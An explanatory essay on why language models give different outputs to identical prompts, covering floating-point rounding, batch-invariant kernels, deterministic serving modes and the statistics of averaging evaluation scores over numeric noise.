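# Should AI evaluators require bit-identical model outputs or treat numerical differences as statistical noise?

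## Why the same prompt can give different answers, and what evaluators disagree about

A large language model is a program that continues text. Evaluators give it a fixed set of prompts and score what it writes, then use the scores to rank models and judge whether a model is safe to release. The same model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, even with every setting unchanged. Some of that variation is deliberate and easy to switch off. Much of the rest comes from rounding in the model's arithmetic, and the rounding varies with how the server groups incoming requests. Numeric noise is the variation that comes only from rounding, while the prompt, the settings and the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) stay the same. Evaluators disagree about whether to eliminate this noise, average over it, or leave it alone and keep records that can account for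 it later.

### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that, after "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", might assign a probability of 0.500 to "eggs", 0.499 to "butter" and 0.001 to everything else. The software adds one token to the text, then repeats the computation on the longer text.

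Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "eggs". Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "butter" comes up about half the time. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and at temperature zero sampling becomes greedy decoding. Computers make random draws with a generator that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence. Seeded sampling records the seed so that anyone can repeat the draws. Without a recorded seed, scores vary from run to run because the random draws differ, and this variation is called sampling noise.

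In theory, greedy decoding and seeded sampling both give identical outputs each time the same prompt is run. Much evaluation work relies on greedy decoding. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) lists its use in evaluation pipelines, regression tests (checks that an update has broken nothing) and set-ups where one model grades another's answers.

Rounding is only one possible cause when outputs fail to repeat. In *Randomness in large language models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) warn researchers who rely on commercial services that companies sometimes update a model without announcing it. *Dating the Model* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which the hidden instructions ahead of a user's prompt include the current date. Once the experimenters held the date fixed, their model returned identical outputs across runs. Neither case is numerical noise, because the weights changed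 in the first and the full prompt changed in the second.

### Rounding and near-ties

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the distance from 1 to 1.0078, so adding 1.0 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives a result that rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then does the same, so the total is exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same answer for these three numbers. Differences in FP32 are smaller but can still occur,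 and the paper also shows that adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders gives totals that differ in the last bit.

Each logit is the result of many long sums of this kind. A discrepancy in the last bits usually doesn't change which token is chosen, because the leading token is well ahead. In the recipe sentence, however, the top two tokens are nearly tied. If a different order of addition shifts the probabilities to 0.499 for "eggs" and 0.500 for "butter", greedy decoding picks "butter". Seeded sampling can be affected in much the same way. Suppose the sampler picks "eggs" for any draw below the probability of "eggs", and the recorded draw is 0.4995. With the same seed, it picks "eggs" when that probability is 0.500 and "butter" when it is 0.499.

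Yuan and colleagues found a real pair like this. In one run of a model, the leading candidates were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%; in another run on the same question, they were "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. The first run's lead of almost six percentage points is a difference of only about 0.125 in logits, and BF16 logits move in coarse steps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured a smallest step of 0.0625 in a small open Qwen model. They state that a token changes exactly when rounding shifts the gap between the top two logits by more than the gap itself, in the direction that closes it. When they ran that model over 32,640 prediction steps in another 16-bit format, tokens changed only where the gap was below 0.05.

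One changed token can change everything after it, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A recipe with butter, for example, continues differently from one with eggs. Yuan and colleagues describe small errors as accumulating over a long answer until the texts separate, but measurements by Chu and colleagues suggest a more abrupt change. They traced the intermediate results that five models store for each token and found that the discrepancy between two runs stayed flat until the first changed token, where it jumped at least twelvefold. This suggests that long answers are more likely to diverge mainly because they contain more points where the leading candidates for the next token are nearly tied, and a different choice at any of these points can change the rest of the text.

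### Why a busy server adds in a different order

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, gives bit-identical results. The routines that language models normally use, called kernels, add numbers in a fixed order for data of a given shape. This means that a common explanation for why the same prompt can give different answers is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, GPUs run thousands of operations in parallel, and the order of addition depends on which operations finish first. Yuan and colleagues give a version of it, as do the economic historians Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*.

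The shape of the computation depends on how many requests the server processes together, as a batch. Servers batch requests because a GPU working on one at a time would be partly idle. With a large batch, each GPU core has enough work to compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each long sum into parts, hands them to different cores and adds up the partial totals, which changes the rounding. Because more traffic means larger batches, the load on the server at a given moment can alter the last bits of everyone's results.

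Caching can also change how an engine, the program that serves a model, groups the numbers it adds. Engines store intermediate results for text they have already processed, and some handle this stored part separately from the new part. Thinking Machines gives the example of an engine that adds in blocks of 32 tokens. If 80 tokens are cached and 48 are new, the engine needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, whereas the same 128 tokens fill exactly four blocks when the cache is empty.

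In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya (2026) found that adding other requests to a batch generally changed the results for the first one, but the wording of those other requests never did. The changes therefore don't mean that one user's text leaks into another's answer. Cankaya also found that the popular explanation holds only for a few kernels for models with weights compressed to integers. These kernels use "atomic" additions, in which each core adds to a shared total whenever it finishes, so their results vary at random.

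Atomic additions aside, a server is deterministic with respect to the whole batch, because the same requests grouped in the same way give the same bits. A user sends only one of those requests and cannot see or control the others, so the server looks random to that user. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a question of what counts as the input. They side with the user, who expects identical answers to identical prompts regardless of what else the machine is doing.

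Numeric noise is also less random than the word "noise" implies. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe it as a small set of arithmetic paths. In their tests, batches of 16, 32 and 64 requests gave exactly the same statistics, which suggests that the same addition rule applied to all three. Running a prompt twice can therefore miss the problem, because two runs on a quiet server may follow the same path and match exactly, but differ from a third run when the server is busier.

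### Serving configuration and serving state

Rounding is affected by both the serving configuration and the serving state. The configuration stays fixed while a server runs, and includes the engine and its version, the type of GPU, the number format, and how the model is divided among GPUs. The state consists of the other requests in the batch and the contents of the cache, which change from request to request. An evaluator who runs a model on their own machines can record the configuration once, but recording the state requires logging something at every step. Cankaya argues that this log can be small, often a single whole number per step for the batch size.

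Inference, the running of a trained model, is batch-invariant if the bits a request gets back do not depend on the other requests processed with it. It is bitwise-deterministic if repeating a request with the same seed on the same serving configuration always returns identical bits. Several engines offer a deterministic mode that enforces this, though it is usually slower than standard serving, which uses settings tuned for throughput. Such a mode removes the influence of the serving state, but changing the configuration, such as the GPU or software version, can still change the bits.

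### Three meanings of reproducibility

If evaluators run a test of 500 harmful requests that a model should refuse once in March and again in June, "the result reproduced" could mean that all 500 answers were identical to the last bit. It could also mean that the model has the same distribution of outputs, so that over many repetitions it would refuse each prompt about as often as before. Or it could mean only that the conclusion still holds, for example that the model refuses more often than its predecessor.

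Joshi and colleagues draw a similar three-way distinction, in which the third category is the stability of an answer's meaning. Johansen and colleagues extend the idea to a study's findings. They compare a language model to a conscientious research assistant, who would label the same documents almost, but not exactly, the same way twice. They propose that a reproduction should pass if its statistics are within, say, 1% of the published ones. They think bit-identity "makes little sense in the age of GPU-based models".

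If a repeat run on the same configuration produces bit-identical outputs, it must also produce the same score and lead to the same conclusion. But evaluators can learn little about the distribution of answers from identical outputs, since an answer that repeats exactly under one seed may appear only half the time under others. Individual answers can also vary when the distribution is stable. Much of the disagreement comes from people defending one of these properties against critics who are thinking of another.

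Some researchers also confuse bitwise determinism with greedy decoding. Johansen and colleagues object that deterministic methods force researchers to use temperature zero, and Joshi and colleagues list the absence of sampling among the requirements. Both claims are out of date, because *Deterministic Inference*, the documentation for the widely used open engine SGLang, describes seeded sampling above temperature zero in its deterministic mode. This is meant for developers who want many different answers, each of them repeatable.

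### What is at stake, and the three answers

How much these differences matter depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator who wants to know whether a gap between two models' average scores is real can tolerate changes in individual answers if they cancel out. Such changes matter more when certifying a safety property. If the claim is that a model never explains how to make a nerve agent, one compliant answer refutes it, so a single flip (a change in a prompt's scored result, such as from refusal to compliance, when only the serving conditions change) could decide the verdict.

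Someone investigating an incident has a particular output to explain and would like to replay it, that is, generate the same tokens again. Outsiders checking a developer's claims also worry that the developer may be cheating. Cankaya, writing with arms-control-style agreements between rival states in mind, points out that if rounding can make honest outputs differ, a dishonest operator can pass off the effects of altered software or hidden messages as rounding.

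Researchers have proposed three answers. Thinking Machines treats numerical noise as a bug that engineers should remove so that the same request always returns the same bits, and it has achieved this with a large open model. Joshi and colleagues would have evaluators run each test many times and report the spread of results, because they view a language model as a probability distribution that a single canonical output misrepresents. Cankaya would leave standard serving as it is and record enough about the configuration and the batches for someone to recompute any output later and check it bit for bit.

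Other work also supports the averaging camp. Coqueret and colleagues want researchers to treat outputs as draws from a distribution, and *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses numeric noise as an effective temperature, in the same units as deliberate sampling. But the camps overlap more than their titles suggest. Joshi and colleagues grant that bitwise determinism is extremely valuable for debugging and some scientific audits, and oppose it only as the default. Yuan and colleagues recommend repeated sampling with error bars to anyone who has the resources for it, and FP32 arithmetic to anyone who must rely on a single greedy run. The camps still disagree about what an evaluator should do by default, and that disagreement depends largely on two questions of fact: how large numeric noise is compared with the other uncertainties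 in a score, and whether a model in deterministic mode still behaves like the one the public uses.

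## The case for requiring bit-identical inference

The best-known evidence for this position is an experiment by Thinking Machines. The team gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. In theory, all the answers should have matched, but there were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the team switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

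Engineers often excuse numeric noise because language models are probabilistic anyway. The team rejects this "defeatism" because engineers can find the cause of the noise and remove it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) apply the point to evaluators. They think creative writing can do without exact repetition, but list evaluation runs, safety audits and regression tests among the tasks that require it.

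### What exact repetition makes possible

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 497 of 500 harmful requests, and a critic doubts the figure. If a rerun under standard serving gives 494, the difference could be due to rounding or to an error or false claim by the developer. With bitwise-deterministic inference, a rerun on the same serving configuration must reproduce all 500 answers exactly. Any difference means that the model, the prompts or the set-up changed, or that someone misreported the result.

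*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) bases a governance proposal on this property, in which independent bodies would rerun open models and publish cryptographic hashes of the results. A hash is a short string computed from a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes, so anyone could check a rerun by comparing two hashes. The idea comes from "reproducible builds", in which volunteers recompile published source code to confirm that it produces the program people download. Hatta accepts that full determinism may be infeasible for training a very large model. In that case, the proposal would have developers state a numerical tolerance and a statistical test in advance.

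Exact repetition also helps explain why a score changed. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran one model on 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. Under standard serving, the final answers to 33 problems changed with the load, and the score ranged from 93.71% to 94.01%. A developer who had updated the model between two of these runs might have credited the update with the improvement. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the text of the answers never changed, so a developer would know that any change in the score came from the update.

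Bit-identical inference identifies the cause of a change in score, but doesn't show that the change matters. A slight adjustment to a model's weights changes which token it picks when two are nearly tied, much as rounding does, and a few of those changes may raise its score by chance. The evaluator still needs statistics to judge whether the new model would also do better on other questions.

The same reasoning applies more strictly to regression tests. When programmers change code that shouldn't affect outputs, such as the request scheduler, they can set a test to fail on any difference. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated test pipelines need identical outputs to separate real changes in behaviour from numeric noise. If outputs vary even when the code hasn't changed, programmers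 have to allow some tolerance, and the test can miss bugs whose effects fall within it.

monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a test of this kind for vLLM, a widely used open engine. The test runs the same prompt with and without a speed-up in which a second model drafts tokens for the main model to check. In vLLM's deterministic mode the two outputs should be equal, but on one type of GPU they sometimes differed. An evaluator who looked only at average scores would probably have missed this. Such a test is little use once the model's weights change, however, because most long answers will then differ somewhere.

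The argument most relevant to safety is about rare outputs. Suppose a model explains how to make a nerve agent in one of 10,000 random samples. The transcript records what the model wrote, but servers normally discard the intermediate numbers that led to it. With a deterministic mode and the recorded seed, researchers can generate the answer again and save those numbers. They can also delete a sentence from the prompt, or switch off part of the network, and run the same seed again. If the model now refuses, they know that their edit, not rounding, caused the change.

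*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about systems in which several models work together. One changed token in one model's message can change how the whole system behaves, which makes faults hard to trace. The paper also supports determinism when one model grades another's answers, because a judge that scores the same answer differently on different days makes comparisons unreliable. A deterministic judge would give the same answer the same score each time, but that score could still be wrong.

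### What a deterministic mode fixes

Batch-invariant kernels add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines had to rewrite three operations that involve long sums: normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers; matrix multiplication; and attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it. In normalisation, each sum stays on a single GPU core, even when the batch is so small that other cores are idle. For matrix multiplication, the team used one compiled kernel configuration for every batch size.

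Attention is harder to make bit-identical because a single core would take too long to work through a long text. Standard kernels split the text into as many equal pieces as they need to keep the GPU busy. A text of 1,000 tokens might be split into four pieces of 250 one time and two pieces of 500 the next, which changes the rounding. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces, so the same text always becomes three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232, whatever else the server is doing.

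The engine must also avoid splitting a prompt partway through one of the pieces that attention processes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, which announced SGLang's deterministic mode in 2025, gives an example in which the engine reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time and two 6,000-token prompts arrive together. Normally, the engine would read the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If attention works in pieces of 2,048 tokens, that split falls inside the second prompt's second piece, and its position depends on the length of the first prompt. The deterministic mode moves the split back to 2,048 tokens, the end of the first piece. Across 50 trials, LMSYS found up to 18 distinct outputs in a single test under standard serving, and one in every test of the deterministic mode.

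Engines also choose among several kernels for the same operation based on batch size. Xin and colleagues point out that two kernels can each be batch-invariant and still round the same sum differently, so the choice of kernel must not depend on the batch either. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM allow only one conservative kernel per operation, which slows inference. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps many of the fast kernels. It analyses the code that chooses between them, finds the few values through which the batch affects the choice, and fixes those values before the server starts.

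Developers have adopted these methods quickly, although much of the demand comes from training and debugging rather than evaluation. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels the engine's deterministic mode as beta but lists dozens of models on which developers have tested it. DeepSeek has built batch-invariant kernels into the training software for its V4 model.

### The guarantee as a contract

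Xin and colleagues write the output of a request as a function:

output = F(prompt, seed; model, deployment, committed settings; batch state)

In symbols, this is y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B). The committed settings T are the values that the operator fixes before serving begins, such as the size of the attention pieces. Together, the deployment D and these settings make up the serving configuration, and the batch state B is the serving state. Let y(B) be the output when only the batch state can vary. Inference is then batch-invariant if

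y(B) = y(B′)

for every pair of batch states B and B′. The guarantee does not cover changes in any of the other terms.

The formula helps distinguish differences that a deterministic mode can prevent from those it can't, such as differences caused by a hidden date in the prompt x. Cooper and colleagues found that when their experiments ran past midnight, the date in the standard template for Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, made outputs differ on up to 37.6% of prompts.

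The committed settings can also change the output. Xin and colleagues tuned Detent separately for three levels of traffic. The settings for the two heavier levels produced identical text, but those for the lightest level divided the attention sums differently, so they could produce different text. An evaluator who wants others to replay a result must therefore publish the settings with it.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) gives a formal definition that compares logits as well as tokens. If two runs share a configuration, a prompt and the initial state of the random number generator, their logits must be bit-identical at every position that both runs reach. Comparing logits is a more sensitive test than comparing text, because two texts may match by chance one day and differ the next.

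The definition does not require the logits to be correct. Qin and colleagues note that an engine that always returned zeros would count as deterministic. An exact replay can therefore confirm that the engine produced a result, but not that it runs the model as its developers intended.

### Many answers from a list of seeds

Because the contract includes a seed, it covers random sampling as well as greedy decoding. LMSYS explains that SGLang makes sampling repeatable by using a fixed formula to turn the seed into a random-looking number for each candidate token. The engine adds each number to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total, so the choice is always the same for a given seed. The numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token comes up with its proper probability across many seeds.

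An evaluator could therefore run each of 500 prompts with seeds 1 to 100 and get 50,000 answers. These would vary as ordinary samples do, so the evaluator could estimate how often the model refuses each prompt and attach error bars. Anyone with the same configuration could also replay any single answer, such as the 73rd answer to the 212th prompt. Xin and colleagues tested this kind of replay with Detent at temperature 1. For each of three models, all 512 answers were bit-identical when the batches and the cache changed.

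SGLang's deterministic mode uses a seed of 42 whenever the user doesn't supply one. An evaluator who sends the same prompt 100 times without setting seeds will therefore get 100 copies of one answer, and could mistake them for evidence that the model always behaves that way.

### Determinism for selected requests

Gond and colleagues want bit-identical results but think batch-invariant kernels are too restrictive. Engineers have to write and maintain a second set of kernels, and every request in a batch slows down even if only one needs exact repetition. Their system, LLM-42, relies on the fact that most standard kernels already add numbers in the same order whenever the computation has the same shape. It generates text at full speed with ordinary batching, then checks it in passes that always have the same shape.

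The server generates a run of tokens, typically 32 to 64. It then feeds them back through the model in a block of fixed size, adding dummy tokens if the run is too short, to see which token the model chooses at each position. If every choice matches, the server releases the tokens to the user. If the first mismatch is at the 20th token, the server keeps the first 19, replaces the 20th with the choice from the checking pass, discards the rest and continues from there. It also overwrites the intermediate results in its cache with those from the checking pass, because small differences left there could change a later token. Since the checking pass decides every token the user sees, the answer doesn't depend on how busy the server was.

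Correcting mismatches is practical because they are rare. In tests with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, more than half of the requests needed no correction. On the most demanding workload, 4,096 requests led to 3,351 corrections, and the server recomputed about 11% of the tokens. Xin and colleagues later adapted LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and found no changed token in 87,916 comparisons. Users turn on the checking for individual requests, so an evaluator could ask for repeatable answers from a server that handles other requests normally.

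### Testing and proving the guarantee

A setting called "deterministic" doesn't always deliver identical bits. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang by changing the batch, the size of the chunks in which the engine reads a prompt, and the contents of the cache. They also compared the logits a model produces when generating text token by token with those it produces when reading the same text all at once. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched in all 784 comparisons, and so did SGLang's with one of its attention kernels. With another kernel, SGLang's mode matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between generating and reading.

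Both modes did worse on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with mismatches in every category. When only the batch changed, vLLM's mode produced matching outputs in 193 or 242 of 296 comparisons, depending on the attention kernel, and SGLang's in 206 or 256. Some mismatches arose because the length of the longest text in the batch affected which version of the attention kernel ran. Qin and colleagues say the mismatches may reflect the limits of what the modes cover rather than bugs, and vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. Evaluators should therefore test a deterministic mode on their own model before promising that a result can be reproduced exactly.

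Tests can only cover the cases that someone thought to try, so Qin and colleagues also built Vosti, an engine with a computer-checked proof of determinism. One part of the proof shows that the cached results for a text always equal those from a fresh computation, however the engine schedules requests, shares the cache or clears it. The other part shows that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a request, whatever the rest of the batch contains. Vosti's outputs also matched in all 5,488 comparisons that the team ran on seven models. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU behave as expected, and that its two parts fit together correctly.

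### Where the guarantee stops

Running a model on another type of GPU can change the bits of its output. Cooper and colleagues ran three small models on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software and greedy decoding. Under standard serving, at least two of the GPUs produced different text for between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test. One reason is that the software picks different kernels for different GPUs. Another is that NVIDIA's specialised circuits for matrix multiplication round differently in each generation, in ways the company doesn't document. Batch-invariant kernels that use these circuits cannot remove the rounding differences.

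Cooper and colleagues found that making rounding errors ten times smaller makes flips only about ten times rarer, and that no level of precision eliminates them. To solve this, they avoided the specialised circuits and computed the sums for the model's main layers in FP32, in the same order on every GPU. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test they tried, all the text matched across the three GPUs. In the other, the output for one problem differed because of an attention kernel they had not replaced.

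Dividing a model differently among GPUs also changes the order of addition. Usually, each GPU holds a slice of the weights and computes part of a sum, and the GPUs then add their parts together. Zhang and colleagues ran competition maths problems with fixed seeds on 12 set-ups, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes. For one Qwen model, standard serving gave an average of 12 different outputs per problem, one for every set-up. Batch-invariant kernels reduced this to about eight. When the team arranged all the additions, within and between GPUs, in one fixed tree that doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, every set-up gave the same output. The current modes in SGLang and vLLM do not include this tree. Xin and colleagues found that both were batch-invariant for two large models on four GPUs, but an evaluator who replays a four-GPU result on eight GPUs should expect different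 bits.

A software update can have the same effect, since a new version of the engine or one of its libraries may use a different kernel. To replay a March result in June, an evaluator needs the old software and the same type of GPU. Outsiders checking a developer's result also need the model's weights, which many companies don't release.

Finally, SGLang's deterministic mode can fail to reproduce outputs even when the configuration stays the same. Xin and colleagues sent it seeded requests together with one request of a different type, which used either greedy decoding or top-p sampling (drawing only from the most probable tokens). The seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests, but stayed the same when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling. Evaluators with their own server can avoid the problem by sending only one type of request, which Detent enforces by refusing the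 others, but evaluators on a shared server can't control what other users send.

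## The case for averaging over numeric noise

Joshi and colleagues want evaluators to run each prompt many times and estimate the model's distribution of answers, rather than make a single answer repeatable. On this view, numeric noise is one more reason why two answers to the same prompt differ, and it matters only if it shifts the estimate or makes it less precise.

### Question noise and prediction noise

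How much repetition helps depends on where the uncertainty in a score comes from. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits it into two parts. Question noise arises because a test contains one set of questions out of many possible ones. Prediction noise arises because a model answers the same question differently from one attempt to the next. Under standard serving, it therefore includes numeric noise as well as sampling noise. If A is the score on a question x, then

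Var(A) = Var[E(A | x)] + E[Var(A | x)]

E means average, Var means variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and "| x" means "for a given question". Var[E(A | x)] is the question noise, which is large when some questions are much harder than others. E[Var(A | x)] is the prediction noise, which is large when the model often gets a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

Making a model deterministic does not reduce question noise, the variation in scores that comes from which questions are chosen. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. A different set of 100 questions would typically move either score by about five, so a gap of two is no evidence that one model is better.

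Evaluators can reduce question noise by giving both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the difficulty cancels out. Wang calculates that on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable if the evaluator ignores the pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

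Averaging helps this much because prediction noise is usually larger than question noise in paired comparisons, as Wang found across more than 100,000 pairs of models. In one experiment with two versions of a coding model, trained differently from the same starting weights, the standard error (the typical error of an average) from question noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Averaging the results of five consecutive training checkpoints raised the gap between the versions from 1.7 standard errors, which chance could easily explain, to 3.5.

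Repeated runs help less at low temperatures, where a model's answers vary less. On a test of code understanding, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and question noise at 0.2. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems, mostly at temperature 0.3. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five times or failed all five. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the error bars on a model's score by only 14% for the median model and at most 23% for any model. These are scores for single models, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't cancel out as it does in a paired comparison. The case for many repeats is therefore strongest when an evaluator compares two similar models at ordinary temperatures.

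### Adding the serving state

To see what numeric noise contributes, write the score as A(x, s, b), where s is the seed and b is the serving state. Splitting the prediction noise again gives three terms:

Var(A) = Var[E(A | x)] + E[Var(E(A | x, b) | x)] + E[Var(A | x, b)]

The first term is still question noise. The second measures how much the model's success rate on a question, averaged over seeds, changes with the serving state. The third is the sampling noise left when the question and serving state are fixed.

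Numeric noise can change many individual answers without changing the overall success rate. Suppose seed 17 produces a correct answer on a quiet server and a wrong one on a busy server, while seed 23 does the opposite. Both answers change with server load, but the success rate over the two seeds is 50% on either server.

For scores that are simply right or wrong, there is a stronger result. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let p be the probability of a right answer to a given question, averaged over seeds and serving states. Because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average of the squared score is also p. The variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, so

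Var(A | x) = p − p² = p(1 − p)

This formula depends only on p, so it gives the same variance whether the answers vary because of the seeds alone or because of both seeds and rounding.

If a model has a 0.7 probability of answering a question correctly, the variance of one run is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the standard error of the average over ten runs with fresh seeds is √(0.21/10), or about 0.145. Rounding under standard serving may change some of the ten answers, but the standard error is the same as in a deterministic mode with fresh seeds. An evaluator who wants a standard error of 0.05 needs 84 runs in either mode.

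Removing numeric noise changes how many runs an evaluator needs only if the success rate p depends on the serving state. Suppose p is 0.6 on a quiet server and 0.8 on a busy one, and each run is equally likely to use either. The average is still 0.7 and the variance still 0.21, of which sampling contributes 0.20 and the serving state 0.01. If a deterministic mode fixed p at 0.8, the variance would be 0.16, and eight runs would be as precise as ten were before. If it fixed p at 0.6, the variance would be 0.24, and the evaluator would need twelve runs. In both cases, the runs would no longer estimate the 0.7 average that users of the ordinary server experience.

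When a judge grades answers from 1 to 10, the average grade no longer determines the variance. The conclusion still holds if the serving state does not change the distribution of grades, but an unchanged average is not enough.

### Does numeric noise call for more runs?

Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, say that researchers who sample in BF16 may need substantially more runs than those who use more precise formats to reach the same statistical confidence. They also warn that error bars that include numeric noise may severely overestimate a model's true uncertainty. When answers are scored right or wrong and each run uses a fresh seed, neither claim holds unless success rates depend on the serving conditions.

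Their evidence is the spread of average scores across six configurations, which combined three batch sizes with two or four GPUs. Some spread is inevitable, because each average comes from a limited number of randomly sampled answers. We can estimate how much from Wang's data, in which a model with average accuracy p has a sampling variance of about p(1 − p)/2 per answer. This is half the value for a single question with success rate p, because models nearly always pass some questions and nearly always fail others. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, a DeepSeek reasoning model averaged about 55%. With 16 answers per problem, or 480 in all, sampling alone should give that average a standard deviation of about √(0.124/480), or 1.6 percentage points.

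The table makes the same comparison for other tests. MATH500 contains 500 competition maths problems, and the figures are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Model and test | Expected from fresh seeds | Measured in BF16 | Measured in FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME, 16 runs | 1.6 | 1.72 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME, 64 runs | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
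| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500, 4 runs | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME, 16 runs | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0 |

The BF16 scores vary about as much as fresh seeds alone would make them vary, or less. Each measured spread comes from only six scores and is itself uncertain by about a third. Some of the FP32 spreads, however, are far too small for independent samples. Qwen2.5 scored exactly 11.46% on AIME in all six configurations, which six independent sets of 480 random answers would almost never do. Most likely, every configuration used the same seeds, and FP32 was precise enough to reproduce nearly the same answers. In that case, FP32 made the score easier to reproduce without making it a better estimate, and new seeds could still move it by about a percentage point.

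Close agreement between runs can be misleading when they reuse the same model outputs. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs to solve 120 visual puzzles, then improved the programs with an automated search. When they repeated the search four times from the same stored programs, the number of puzzles solved had a standard deviation of 0.19. When they asked the model for new programs each time, the standard deviation was 2.24, so an error bar based on the stored programs would have been more than ten times too small.

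### Greedy decoding

The p(1 − p) argument assumes random sampling, which greedy decoding does not use. In a given serving state, each question has one fixed outcome, so any variation between runs on the same configuration comes from numeric noise. A deterministic mode removes all of this variation, so a second run adds no information.

Bit-identical runs repeat the same answer, but that answer depends on an arbitrary order of addition. Another order, equally correct, might have resolved a near-tie the other way. In Yuan and colleagues' greedy runs, for example, the DeepSeek model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems in BF16, depending on the configuration. In FP32, it solved 13 in all six configurations.

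The agreement among all six scores is little evidence that 13 out of 30, or 43%, is close to the model's general ability. With only 30 problems, question noise alone gives a standard error of about nine percentage points. The same model averaged about 54% when Yuan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7. Near-ties may not explain this gap, since greedy decoding and sampling can differ for reasons unrelated to rounding. But an evaluator who saw only the six matching scores would have had no evidence of the gap.

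Averaging greedy outputs over different serving states would be a poor way to explore near-ties, because a server may follow only a few arithmetic paths, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found. Sampling with different seeds explores many more answers, with known probabilities. Fixing the rounding also leaves other arbitrary choices in place. In *Dating the Model*, changing the batch size varied a model's accuracy by 0.61% of its average, while shuffling the order of the multiple-choice options varied it by 0.75%.

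### When a whole run shares one state

Averaging can fail when the same disturbance affects every question. Error bars normally shrink as a test gets longer because lucky and unlucky answers cancel out. In an appendix, Wang notes that the formula for these error bars assumes randomness affects each question independently. This holds for sampling seeds but not for the seed used to train a model, which affects all its answers together. A serving state that lasts for a whole run could do the same.

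With N questions and K runs, the variance of the average score is then

Q/N + S/(NK) + V/K

Q is the question noise and S is the sampling noise, both for a single answer. V is the variance between states in the whole-test success rate. Adding questions reduces Q/N and S/(NK) but leaves V/K unchanged. If all K runs share the same state, adding runs doesn't reduce the contribution from V either.

Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.7 on each of 500 questions, and the state during one run raises every rate by 0.01. The standard error from sampling is about 0.02, so the shift is hard to notice. With 50,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.002, but the score is still 0.01 too high, which is about five times the standard error.

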